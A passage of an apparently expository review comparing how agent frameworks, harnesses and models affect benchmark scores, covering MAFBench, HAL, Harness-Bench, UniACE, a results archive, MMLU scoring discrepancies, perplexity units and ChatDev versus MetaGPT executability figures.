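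Concordia took 30.6 seconds, about three model calls and some 100,000 characters of output to add two and two. To find out whether every simulation-style framework would be this slow, Orogat and colleagues wrote a minimal one. It answered in 522 milliseconds, 14 of them outside the model call, so a shared environment adds little delay, at least when little happens in it. They attribute Concordia's slowness to its Game Master, which sends decisions and narrative updates through the model, and to its persistent loops and saving of state. Since 28.6 of the 30.6 seconds were spent outside the model calls, the loops and the saving of state must account for most of the delay.

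The earlier version of the paper gave a range of 1.3 to 117 times a direct call, while the new version gives 1.1 to 62. The order of frameworks from light to heavy is probably more stable than any exact multiple. A fixed delay also matters less on real tasks. An extra 20 milliseconds per call would be hard to notice in a trip booking that takes the agents several minutes, although the 28 seconds would still be obvious.

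A small trip-planning example gives a better idea of the overhead frameworks add when agents have a task to complete. Orogat and colleagues used four roles to plan a four-day New York trip on a 500-dollar budget, with the same model and tools in each framework. LangGraph made four model calls and used 138 input tokens. CrewAI made seven calls and used 2,677, partly because each specialist calls the model again after receiving a tool result. But the LangGraph version ran its tools as fixed steps in the graph, so the model didn't process tool descriptions or select tools. A LangGraph developer could have designed this differently, so the comparison reflects that choice as well as the framework.

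When the researchers let the model decide whether to use a tool in LangGraph, GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini never used the tool when the prompt described it as optional, and it produced no valid plan. It completed the task when the prompt named the tool as the way to obtain prices. Claude Opus 5 used the tool with either prompt. The researchers therefore decided not to publish a comparison of tool use between frameworks, because the results would have ranked the models instead.

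### Memory settings

To compare memory, Orogat and colleagues ran four frameworks on MemoryAgentBench, which tests whether agents can find facts in long histories, learn during a session, understand long texts and replace outdated information. All the main runs used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The frameworks' average scores over the four abilities ranged from 6.1 to 23.8 out of 100.

The lowest score, 6.1, came from OpenAI's SDK with the least recent history in its prompt. The framework's score rose step by step to 20.6 as that amount increased. The best scores of the four frameworks were 23.8 for LangGraph, 20.6 for OpenAI's SDK, 13.5 for CrewAI and 12.5 for Agno. One setting within OpenAI's SDK therefore moved the score by 14.5 points, more than the 11.3 points between the best and worst frameworks at their best settings. A published result that names the framework but not this setting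 would omit the more important fact. The increase is also hard to reconcile with the paper's advice never to rely on larger context windows, although that advice fits the results for some individual abilities better than it fits the average.

LangGraph did best when it only searched a store of past material, without adding recent history to the prompt. A version that did both came close, at 23.3. This ranking is fragile because the researchers ran each configuration only once and the gap depends on one summarisation test. Every score on that test is a multiple of ten, which suggests it had very few scored items. If the search-only version had scored ten points lower on it, it would have fallen to about 22.6 and lost its lead.

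The search-only version's average rose from 23.8 to 30.8 when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, above every configuration with the weaker model. Its score for finding facts hardly changed, at 33.7, while the weaker model had reached 44.9 with the combined memory. For that ability, the memory design seems to matter more than the choice between these two models. Only one design was tested on Haiku, so there is no second ranking to support the paper's broader conclusion that a stronger model does not change how memory designs rank.

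### Planning formats

The planning experiment mostly uses one framework, CrewAI, which can prompt the model for a plan in a prescribed format before the model starts work. Orogat and colleagues compared this with no plan and with a free-form plan that they added outside the framework. They tested ten models on 1,319 school mathematics questions (GSM8K), 1,221 questions of everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and 100 harder mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

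The prescribed format sharply lowered the scores of several small models. Qwen-7B fell from 69.9 to 37.6 percent on the everyday questions, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 80 to 48 percent on the harder problems. Qwen-7B broke the format on 84.7 percent of the school mathematics questions, and GPT-OSS-20B did so on 49 percent of the harder problems. CrewAI could not read these plans, even when the reasoning in them was good. Free-form plans avoided these failures and raised Qwen-7B's score on school mathematics from 13.0 to 28.7 percent.

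The researchers conclude that formatting failures are the main reason for the losses among weaker models. But GPT-4.1 followed the format every time, and its score still fell from 86 to 60 percent on the harder problems and from 94.2 to 80.7 percent on school mathematics. Free-form plans reduced its school mathematics score even further, to 78.2 percent. Either the plan itself or the way it enters the prompt must have lowered GPT-4.1's scores.

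The three newest models in the test, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, never broke the format, and for the most part their accuracy hardly changed. With CrewAI's planning, however, the GPT-5.6 models took 2.5 to 4 times as long as without it, and Opus 5 took 9 to 15 times as long. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would show almost no difference between running these models with and without planning.

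This is the only MAFBench experiment that directly checks how much results vary by chance. The researchers repeated the harder mathematics problems five times with four of the models, and accuracy varied by at most 4.1 points. The 32-point drop for GPT-OSS-20B is far outside that range, but a difference of one or two points could be due to chance. The researchers also use this check to justify single runs elsewhere in the study, though it didn't directly test variation in memory tests or groups of agents, where one early mistake can alter everything that follows.

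### Communication graphs instead of frameworks

The coordination experiment has the largest groups, with 4, 8, 16, 50 or 100 agents. It uses AgentsNet, a benchmark in which agents exchange messages only with their neighbours in a graph. In one task, each agent has to choose a colour different from its neighbours'. In another, called consensus, all the agents have to agree on one value. Orogat and colleagues kept the model fixed and compared a chain, a hierarchy, three kinds of sparse graph and a graph in which every agent can message all the others.

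Only the fully connected graph reached consensus reliably at every size. But in the matching task, where agents have to pair up by mutual agreement, it succeeded 24 percent of the time with 50 agents, compared with 80 percent for the hierarchy. Agents chose colours successfully on most of the sparse graphs, because each agent needs to know only its neighbours' choices.

The researchers label their results "graph-based", "role-based" and "GABM-based" (the paper's term for simulation-style), but they didn't run the tasks on any framework of these kinds. They built all the graphs with their own software, because existing frameworks don't let agents exchange messages over several rounds in arbitrary arrangements. They acknowledge this and describe the results as being about structures, free from the quirks of particular frameworks. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect a system written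 in LangGraph to coordinate better or worse than one written in CrewAI, since a developer could build a chain or a hierarchy in either.

The label is most misleading for the simulation-style case. Concordia's agents interact only with the Game Master, so 100 agents would have 100 connections, all to the Game Master. The fully connected graph that represents them has 4,950 connections between agents. The two arrangements might produce similar results if the Game Master showed every agent the same information, but the researchers leave coordination through a shared environment to future work.

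The consensus results don't establish that sparse graphs make agreement impossible either. The researchers set the maximum number of rounds at 2D + 1, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents. In a fully connected graph D is 1, so the limit is three rounds, and they report that these groups reached consensus in three. If D is 7, the limit is 15 rounds, and a message that every agent forwards faithfully would reach the whole group in 7. The sparse groups therefore had time to share the necessary information and still failed. The researchers attribute this to separate clusters that formed and could not merge. Whether clusters merge depends partly on what agents choose to forward and how they respond to disagreement, and a different model might do both better.

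### Can a fixed model show that architecture matters more?

Orogat and colleagues conclude that coordination is "governed by communication topology, not by agent intelligence". Their experiment supports the claim about topology for the model they used, but it cannot support the claim about intelligence, because the agents' intelligence never varied. Holding the model fixed is the right way to isolate the effect of a graph or a memory design, but it makes the effect of the model impossible to measure. To compare the two effects, researchers have to vary both, as Emde and colleagues did.

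MAFBench's planning experiment also varies the model, which matters far more than the framework. Without any plan, accuracy on school mathematics ranges from 13.0 percent for Qwen-7B to 97.7 percent for Opus 5, a difference of almost 85 points. The largest loss from CrewAI's format on any of the three tests is 32 points. MAFBench also states that architectural bottlenecks persist across generations of models. Its results support this for the added time, but the accuracy loss from CrewAI's format nearly disappears with the newest models.

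The contrast with MASEval comes largely from the choice of models. Emde and colleagues picked three models that a developer might reasonably consider for the same job, while the planning experiment's models range from a small open-weight model to one of the strongest available a few months ago. The choice of frameworks could also make their effect look large or small, because Concordia and LangGraph differ enormously in speed while LangGraph and OpenAgents are almost equally fast. Any claim that the framework matters as much as the model should therefore list the frameworks and models compared.

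In the MASEval results on the MACS travel tasks, each of the three models' scores differed by at least 11 points between frameworks, with the tasks and scoring unchanged. If two papers report a gap of that size for the same model in different frameworks, the frameworks' defaults and chance variation in a single run could explain all of it.

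## Experiments that run whole agents across several benchmarks

Emde and colleagues could measure the effect of a framework because they built the same agents in each framework. Developers more often use a finished agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with its own prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. To compare agents like these, researchers run them whole, often on benchmarks designed for other software.

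Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that scores for complete agent systems like these should not be ranked with scores for models inside a fixed harness. A model that leads in the fixed harness may not lead when each model runs in its own harness.

### Connecting a finished agent to someone else's benchmark

*General Agent Evaluation* (Bandel et al., 2026) presents Exgentic, which compares complete general-purpose agents by connecting each agent's existing interface to the protocol a benchmark already uses. Suppose a coding agent that can only read files and run commands takes the trip-booking test, with its simulated customer and booking tools. A mediating layer would present the messages and tools in a form the agent can use, turn each of its actions into the call the benchmark expects, and translate the result back. This leaves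 the agent's prompts, memory and retry rules unchanged, along with the benchmark's tasks, database and scoring. In principle, a three-agent system could take the test too.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It breaks each benchmark into instructions, tools and an environment, and discards the benchmark's own prompts, message format and control loop. It runs the model on every benchmark in a single harness and scores the results by each benchmark's original success criteria. Claude Code could not be tested this way, because UniACE would replace everything except the model. Exgentic can help a developer choose an agent, whereas UniACE compares models in its own harness. UniACE's developers acknowledge that the results depend on that harness and don't claim to have removed its effect.

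Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), require only that an agent have one Python function that takes a task as input and returns the responses. They still had to change many agents. Some worked only with one company's models until the team added a library that can call other companies' models. Some failed without an error message, which would have made them look less capable than they were.

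A benchmark and a harness may conflict even when neither has been altered. AssistantBench, one of HAL's benchmarks, includes an instruction to the agent to return a blank answer if it cannot find the information. The harness that HAL ran on it instead has an instruction to write an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the evaluator counted the explanation as a wrong answer. An adapter that passed on both instructions would preserve this conflict.

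In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid such conflicts by writing their own 300 office, data and software tasks. They run finished harnesses on these tasks with many models, so their study covers one benchmark with six categories of work, not several benchmarks by different authors.

| | Held constant | Varied | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Each benchmark's tasks and scoring | Nine models; two usable harnesses on three of the nine benchmarks | 21,730 runs, about 40,000 dollars |
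| Harness-Bench | Tasks, starting files, scoring, a limit of 150 turns | Seven harnesses and ten models | 20,454 runs, about 4,000 dollars for the hosted models |
| UniACE | Harness, a limit of 20 steps, temperature 0 | 15 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model on each | More than 400,000 runs, 5 billion tokens |

The Harness-Bench cost is based on its average of 25 cents per run at list prices and excludes two models that the team ran on its own machines. HAL's runs cost almost two dollars each. UniACE's totals imply about 12,500 tokens per run, but most averages in its results are higher, so its token count is best treated as rough.

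### Two harnesses and two Opus models

HAL improves comparability mainly by running many models with the same harness. Kapoor and colleagues report that, before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL is much less useful for comparing harnesses. On most benchmarks it uses a single harness written for that benchmark, so changing the benchmark also changes the harness.

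HAL compares a specialised harness with a general one, which its team built in smolagents, on each of two benchmarks. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, and the specialised CORE-Agent beat the general harness in 9 of 12 model configurations. On a small version of SWE-bench, the specialised harness did better in 11 of 12. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

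On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, the better harness depended on the model. Claude models scored higher with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models scored higher with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one run with BrowserUse cost $1,577 and another with SeeAct cost $171, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. But the first run used Claude Sonnet 4 and the second used GPT-5, so the ninefold gap in cost combines the effects of harness and model.

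*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), an archive of evaluation results, gives a cleaner example from later HAL data. It compares CORE-Agent with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Claude Code was cheaper with both models, but it was substantially more accurate with one and less accurate with the other.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose a new harness raises one model's score by 20 points and lowers another's by 10. Its average effect is a gain of 5 points, which describes neither model. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, here 30 points.

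Cost can also depend on the benchmark. Batzner and colleagues report that on CocoaBench, a test of general digital agents, Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On the general tasks of Harness-Bench, with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw was cheaper, at 32 cents per task against 38 for Codex. The two comparisons used different models and probably different software versions, so the tasks may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, neither result supports a general claim about which harness is cheaper.

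### Dividing the Harness-Bench scores between model and harness

Harness-Bench is better suited to measuring interactions because it pairs each of its seven harnesses with each of its ten models on 274 general tasks. Programs check the files and data the agent leaves behind. Each task has three to seven scored parts, and a part counts only if all its checks pass. Tampering with protected files, disclosing sensitive data or taking a prohibited action reduces the whole score to zero.

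Yao and colleagues calculate what each pair of model and harness would score if the effects of the two added up. Kimi-K3 averages 66.0 points across the harnesses. Claude Code averages 65.9 points across the models, about one point above the overall average of 65.0, so the pair should score about 67. It scored 60.0, and the shortfall of about 7 points is the interaction for that pair.

Repeating the same calculation for all 70 pairs allows the variation in the published scores to be divided into shares, using squared deviations. These shares depend heavily on which models are included.

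| Models | Share due to model | Share due to harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| The eight hosted models | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Qwen has this much influence because it scored 65.1 with OpenCode but only 25.9 with Goose. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its runs in each harness. In Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to nonexistent tools across 33 tasks, and all but one of these calls were for a file-reading tool. OpenCode has such a tool, while agents in Goose are meant to read text files through the command line, as the other models did. These calls explain at most about 13 of the 39 points between the two scores, even if they made Qwen lose every point on all 33 tasks. In some other Goose runs, Qwen reached the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the plan it was supposed to carry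 out.

The bottom row is closest to the situation of a developer choosing between commercial models. It resembles what Emde and colleagues found with MASEval, where the harness mattered about as much as the model among models of similar strength. But roughly three quarters of the harness share comes from Nanobot, which averages 64.4 with these eight models, while the other six harnesses each average between 67.3 and 68.7. A developer who avoids Nanobot has little to gain, on average, from choosing carefully among the other six.

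Chance accounts for an unknown part of the last column. *MedicalHarness (2026)*, a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, treats variation between repeated runs as a fourth component, alongside model, harness and interaction. Harness-Bench ran each combination once, so its data can't separate this variation from the interaction. If the score for a single task had a standard deviation of about 31 points between runs, chance alone would produce an interaction as large as the one among the hosted models. That would be a lot on a scale from 0 to 100, but a single safety violation can turn a high score into zero.

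Yao and colleagues tested indirectly whether models benefit from having their own harness. They chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then compared these choices with a single shared harness on other tasks. The average score changed by at most 0.14 points, so the apparent matches between model and harness were of almost no practical use by that measure. However, the share of tasks with full credit rose by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. Matching harness to model seems to help agents finish the last missing part of a task more than it raises their partial credit.

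Counting only fully completed tasks also changes which harness looks best. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code has the highest average score, but OpenClaw fully completes more tasks and costs less. With GLM-5.3, the share of fully completed tasks ranges from 22.3 percent in Codex to 35.8 percent in OpenCode, although their average scores differ by less than two points. Higher spending does not reliably improve results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot costs almost three times as much as OpenClaw and fully completes fewer tasks.

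Harness-Bench cannot show whether these patterns would hold on another group's benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit (2026)* examines this with four harnesses, five models and three benchmarks. It also cites the ALE-Claw analysis, in which scores differed more between models than between harnesses. That is compatible with the Harness-Bench results, because the model's share there ranges from 31 to 71 percent depending on which models are included.

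### One harness for seven benchmarks

UniACE varies the model and the benchmark but not the harness, so its runs alone cannot separate the model's effect on scores from the harness's. Zhu and colleagues instead compare their scores with those in the benchmarks' own reports for the same models. Of the 46 scores compared, 24 are higher in UniACE and 22 are lower, many of them by more than 20 points.

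On the retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, GPT-4o scored 61.2 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0 in the original harness. In UniACE the ranking reversed, with GPT-4o at 28.7 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo at 55.7. After reading traces, the researchers suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short calls that the harness could execute, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its calls or broke the format. GPT-3.5-Turbo also gained 26.6 points on AgentBench's database tasks, mostly, they believe, because UniACE accepts structured tool calls, whereas the original harness extracted actions from plain text.

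The comparison with published scores is weaker evidence than Harness-Bench's pairs. The original runs happened at different times and possibly used different versions of the same models. Where a benchmark needs a language model as judge, UniACE uses Gemini 3 Flash, which may be stricter or more lenient than the original judge. Some of UniACE's main results also come from saved copies of web pages instead of the live web.

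For two web research tests, Zhu and colleagues publish a third score, from their own harness, UniACE, with live web access. This helps to separate the effect of changing the harness from the effect of using saved pages. On the web search part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 22.5 percent in the original harness, 24.5 percent in UniACE with live access and 59.0 percent in UniACE with saved pages, so almost all of the improvement came with the saved pages. On the research tasks of MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.1, 30.6 and 68.3 in the same three setups. Its score fell by more than 50 points with the change of harness and regained most of that loss with the saved pages. The researchers caution that saved pages also change what the agent can find and how the text looks, so the gain does not measure the unreliability of the live web alone.

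### Which of these studies include several agents

UniACE is the only one of these projects that reports results on a benchmark designed for groups of agents, MultiAgentBench. Six of its eight scores are lower than the published ones. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, fell from 72.1 to 38.4 on the bargaining tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the change to replacing the benchmark's own orchestration, prompts and tool formats with their general harness. This replacement alters a multi-agent benchmark more than a single-agent one, because the orchestration determines which agents talk to each other. Llama's low score may mean that the model negotiates badly, or that the new harness makes negotiating harder.

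HAL and Harness-Bench do not vary the number of agents. Some harnesses in Harness-Bench may call helpers, since its request counts include delegated calls, but the results do not show what the helpers contributed. Exgentic compares whole agents, so a high score for a multi-agent entry would not show whether using several agents helped. A study has to test both a single agent and several agents on the same tasks to show that.

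### Several agents against five votes

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatically designed multi-agent systems with a single model that reasons through each question five times and returns the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Some of the six, such as AFlow and ADAS, search for a good arrangement of agents before the test. Others, such as DyLAN and MAS-Zero, adjust the team for each question.

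They used four language models on science questions (GPQA-Diamond), difficult mathematics (HLE-Maths), software repairs (SWE-Bench Lite) and research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus). They also wrote a fifth test, SMFR, which involves working out when several investors would have reached a profit target. It suits a group of agents because each investor's calculation can be done separately. The table gives the results for GPT-5, with the most accurate of the six automatic systems on each test.

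| | Single model, five answers: accuracy (cost in dollars) | Best automatic multi-agent system: accuracy (cost in dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.4 (46) | MaAS, 87.0 (39) |
| HLE-Maths | 33.9 (116) | MAS-Zero, 38.2 (1,288) |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 57.1 (286) | DyLAN, 56.0 (227) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9 (67) | MaAS, 81.6 (126) |
| SMFR | 57.0 (478) | MAS-Orchestra, about 63 (910) |

The multi-agent systems did clearly better only on mathematics and on the investor test. Some of them also beat the single model at mathematics when run with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o, a weaker model, did not improve significantly with any of the automatic systems on either test. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before coordination can help it.

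The researchers recorded the systems' costs but did not match them. The single model always gave five answers, while the multi-agent systems mostly ran with their default settings. The researchers say the automatic systems often cost ten times as much. That is true of some, such as MAS-Zero and ADAS on the science questions, but with GPT-5 on the four public benchmarks, 9 of the 24 multi-agent results cost less than the single model's five answers. The costs also include the search for a design, which a company using the same system for a year would pay for only once.

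If a multi-agent system cost more than the single model and still scored lower, the unequal budget strengthens the case against it. But the comparison doesn't show how a cheaper multi-agent system would have scored with an equal budget. Costs were closest for DyLAN and the single model on the mathematics problems with GPT-5, at $115 and $116. DyLAN scored 35.5 percent and the single model 33.9, a difference smaller than DyLAN's variation between runs.

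Two other choices favour the single model. Its scores are the best across several sets of runs, while the multi-agent scores are mostly averages of three. To save time and money, the researchers also shortened ADAS's search when it used GPT-5, which may have left it with worse designs. The overall result is still credible, partly because several of the researchers helped develop MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra and so had little reason to make these systems look bad.

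Their inspection of the systems explains much of the result. DyLAN's agents agreed at once on more than 90 percent of questions with GPT-5, leaving nothing to discuss. Replacing its specialists with four identical assistants changed accuracy on the science questions from 53.4 to 54.4 percent. AFlow's search often ended with a workflow that runs the same question three times and combines the answers, which is nearly the same as the baseline. Several of these systems therefore behaved much like one model making repeated attempts.

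A hand-designed system did far better on the investor test. One agent works out the structure of the problem, a second finds the relevant prices and a third calculates, while an ordinary Python program passes the work between them and picks the winner. With GPT-5, the system reached 96.5 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for the single model, and cost only 16 percent more. With GPT-4o, it made almost no difference. Jwalapuram and colleagues take this as evidence that several agents can help when an expert designs the system for the task. But the single model did not have the Python program or the expert's breakdown of the problem, either of which might account for much of the gain. Testing this would require giving a single agent the same program, steps and budget.

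## What archives of published results show

Experiments like HAL and Harness-Bench cost thousands of dollars, so most readers who want to compare agent systems have to rely on published scores. Archives collect these scores so that researchers can look for patterns without running new experiments. The evidence is observational, because nobody assigned models to harnesses at random. A company may test its model in the harness that suits it best, and a research group may never publish a disappointing result. Readers can't detect either choice from the scores alone.

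Every Eval Ever, the source of the comparison between CORE-Agent and Claude Code, is an archive of this kind. Batzner and colleagues described it in a June 2026 paper, when it held more than 200,000 results. It combines a common format for evaluation results with a public database that anyone can add to, and it runs no evaluations itself.

### One record in five blocks

A record covers one evaluation run of one model. Suppose the group whose three-agent system completed 55 of 100 trips submitted its result. The table shows what each of the format's five blocks might contain.

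| Block | Contents | Entry for the trip result |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, how the archive obtained it, and whether the evaluator also developed the model | The group ran the test and submitted the result itself |
| Model | The model's name, and the online platform or local program that ran it | GPT-5-mini, through OpenAI's service |
| Generation settings | Temperature, token limits and similar settings | Temperature 1.0 |
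| Results | The score, its range and uncertainty, and whether lower is better | 55 percent of trips completed; higher is better |
| Individual tasks (optional) | Prompts, answers, scores and, for agents, tool calls | 100 conversations with their tool calls |

Contributors have to fill in only a few fields. If they don't know the temperature, they leave it out, and the format treats it as missing instead of assuming a default. This lets the archive accept old, poorly documented results that a stricter format would exclude. But two records may then list the same model and benchmark without enough detail to show whether the settings matched.

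Converters translate the logs of three widely used evaluation tools into the common format. Stanford's HELM splits the record of a run across at least four files, which its converter combines. The lm-eval-harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, records whether higher scores are better on a metric, while the archive records whether lower scores are better, so the converter reverses the entry. The converter for Inspect AI is the most useful for agents because it can preserve the available tools, limits, retry settings and tool calls.

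Some conversions involve guesswork. The lm-eval-harness converter has to infer the model's name from a line of loosely structured settings. If it finds no numerical score for a question, it records a zero and marks the answer as wrong, so a reader who looked only at the score could mistake missing data for a wrong answer.

When two results conflict, the archive keeps both. Each run has its own identifier, and a program that checks submissions flags likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. Nobody can edit an accepted record. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record, and the old one remains with a pointer to its replacement. Maintainers can also mark records as disputed or retracted.

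Batzner and colleagues give the example of developers who object that a leaderboard tested their agent in an outdated harness. The original score would stay, with a note about the dispute, and the developers could add a score from the current version. No such dispute has arisen yet, so these rules are largely untested. They also leave users to decide which records describe the same test before averaging them.

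### What the records leave out

On 4 May 2026, the archive covered 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. The model total is a count of names, and the same model can appear under more than one. The list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Merging them would move the model from seventh and eighth place to second. The list also has an entry for humans.

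Every record includes the model's name, but the settings are often missing. Averaged across the 31 formats, the metric is given in 77 percent of rows, the inference platform (the online service that ran the model) in 27 percent, and the temperature in 23 percent. When Batzner and colleagues count all rows together instead, the platform is missing or marked as unknown in 98 percent.

Both platform figures can be true because the first weights each format equally and the second weights each row equally. Suppose a smaller archive has ten formats. One has 9,910 rows, none of which names a platform. The other nine have 10 rows each, and in three of them every row names a platform. Only 30 of the 10,000 rows name a platform, or 0.3 percent. But the average across formats is 30 percent, because three of the ten formats are at 100 percent and the other seven are at zero.

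Every Eval Ever is similarly lopsided. About 71 percent of its runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Only about 2,400 rows in the whole archive include a platform name, so less than 2 percent of the alphaXiv rows can have one.

The 27 percent is an average across formats, so it describes a format's typical practice, but the 98 percent is more relevant to someone who looks up a score at random. The 23 percent for temperature is also an average across formats, so the share of individual rows that state it could be much lower. These gaps matter because the same model can give different results on different platforms. For example, Azure rejects some prompts before they reach the model.

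### LLaMA 65B at 63.7 and 48.8

A 2023 case shows how much a missing detail can matter. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower on it there than in its developers' paper. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, traced the gap to the software that scored the test.

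The original MMLU program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM has the model write an answer and checks whether it is the correct letter. The January 2023 version of the lm-eval-harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text.

Suppose the correct answer is A, but the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", followed by A. The original program awards the point because it compares only the four letters. HELM doesn't, because the model would write "Zygote". With the harness, the result depends on the probability the model assigns to every word of each answer, so the model can lose the point if the correct answer is worded unusually.

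| | Original program | HELM | lm-eval-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points with HELM but trailed it by 3.9 points with the harness. LLaMA 65B scored 14.9 points lower with the harness than with HELM, while GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7.7 points higher, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap.

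EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original program, so a reader needs the harness's version as well as its name to interpret an old score. HELM's scoring method also changed. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports a new run of the test on the major models, scored differently from an earlier version of HELM. Every Eval Ever keeps both LLaMA scores and has fields for the name and version of the software that produced each.

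### One loss and two perplexities

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Researchers often use it to check whether a compressed model still works well. A program adds up the model's loss, which grows when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually follows. It then divides the total by the length of the text and uses the result as an exponent:

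perplexity = e^(total loss / length)

The length can be counted in words or in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. For Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Batzner and colleagues report 5.47 from a script that divides by tokens and 8.79 from the lm-eval-harness, which divides by words.

The natural logarithms of 5.47 and 8.79 give a loss of 1.699 per token and 2.174 per word. If the total loss is the same, the text must have 2.174 / 1.699, or about 1.28, tokens per word. A 1,000-word passage would then have 1,280 tokens and a total loss of 2,174, which is about 1.70 per token (e^1.70 is 5.47) and 2.174 per word (e^2.174 is 8.79).

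A team that compressed Llama-2-7B and measured a perplexity of 8.79 per word with the harness might compare this with a published figure of 5.47 per token and conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, even if its predictions hadn't changed. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models, because models divide text into tokens differently. The perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an older model, is about twice that of Llama-2-7B per token (10.86 against 5.47) but only 1.4 times as high per word (12.29 against 8.79).

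Batzner and colleagues state that each pair of values comes from the same total loss. The same calculation for OPT-6.7B gives only 1.05 tokens per word, which looks low for a model that splits many words into pieces. The two values came from different programs, so the losses may not have been exactly equal. Dividing the same loss by the number of words instead of tokens would still change the result.

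### ChatDev and MetaGPT in the original papers

The executability figures of 88 percent for ChatDev and 41 percent for MetaGPT both come from the ChatDev paper, although Meiklejohn attributes the 41 percent to MetaGPT's own paper. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines executability as the share of programs that compile and run directly. It reports 88.0 percent for ChatDev and 41.5 percent for MetaGPT, both using GPT-3.5 and tasks from a dataset that the ChatDev team compiled.

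*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses the same word for a different measure. People rated programs from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless), and MetaGPT averaged 3.75 while ChatDev averaged 2.25. Each team therefore found its own system better, using its own tasks and measure.

The different scales don't fully explain the disagreement. Hong and colleagues also list separate ratings for seven tasks, where a rating of at least 2 means the program runs. By that standard, all seven of MetaGPT's programs ran, compared with five (71 percent) of ChatDev's. Even after this rough conversion, MetaGPT is ahead in Hong and colleagues' paper and far behind in the other.

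The choice of model may explain part of the difference. In a separate test on five tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. The main comparison seems to have used GPT-4, since MetaGPT averaged 541 seconds in it, close to its 553 seconds with GPT-4 and far from its 75 with GPT-3.5. The tasks also differed. Five of the seven in MetaGPT's comparison were small games, while ChatDev's dataset has 1,200 descriptions of software for education, work, daily life, games and creative projects.

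The result also depends on who judges the programs. Qian and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare programs from the two systems. People chose ChatDev's program in 88 percent of comparisons, but GPT-4 chose it in only 57 percent.

Later papers report other values. *Co-Saving* (2025) gives an executability of 36.8 percent for ChatDev and 11.2 percent for MetaGPT. ChatDev still scores higher, as in its own paper, but both values are less than half of those reported there. The formula for "quality" has also changed. Qian and colleagues multiply completeness, executability and consistency, but the numbers published in *Co-Saving* fit only if the product also includes a fourth measure, granularity: for ChatDev, 0.904 × 0.368 × 0.790 × 0.575 is about 0.151.

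New comparisons can also reuse old figures. *UA-ChatDev* (2026) presents a modified version of ChatDev and reports a quality score of 0.649 with the model Qwen 2.5, against 0.395 for the original. The original's scores for completeness, consistency and quality match those published in 2023 to three decimal places, so they were probably copied from the earlier paper. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of the new method with that of switching from GPT-3.5 to Qwen 2.5.

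The archive's field for the evaluator's interests distinguishes model developers from independent evaluators. The ChatDev team would count as independent because it didn't develop GPT-3.5, but the main problem here is that it was comparing its own agent system with a competitor's.

### An attempt to reproduce HELM's results

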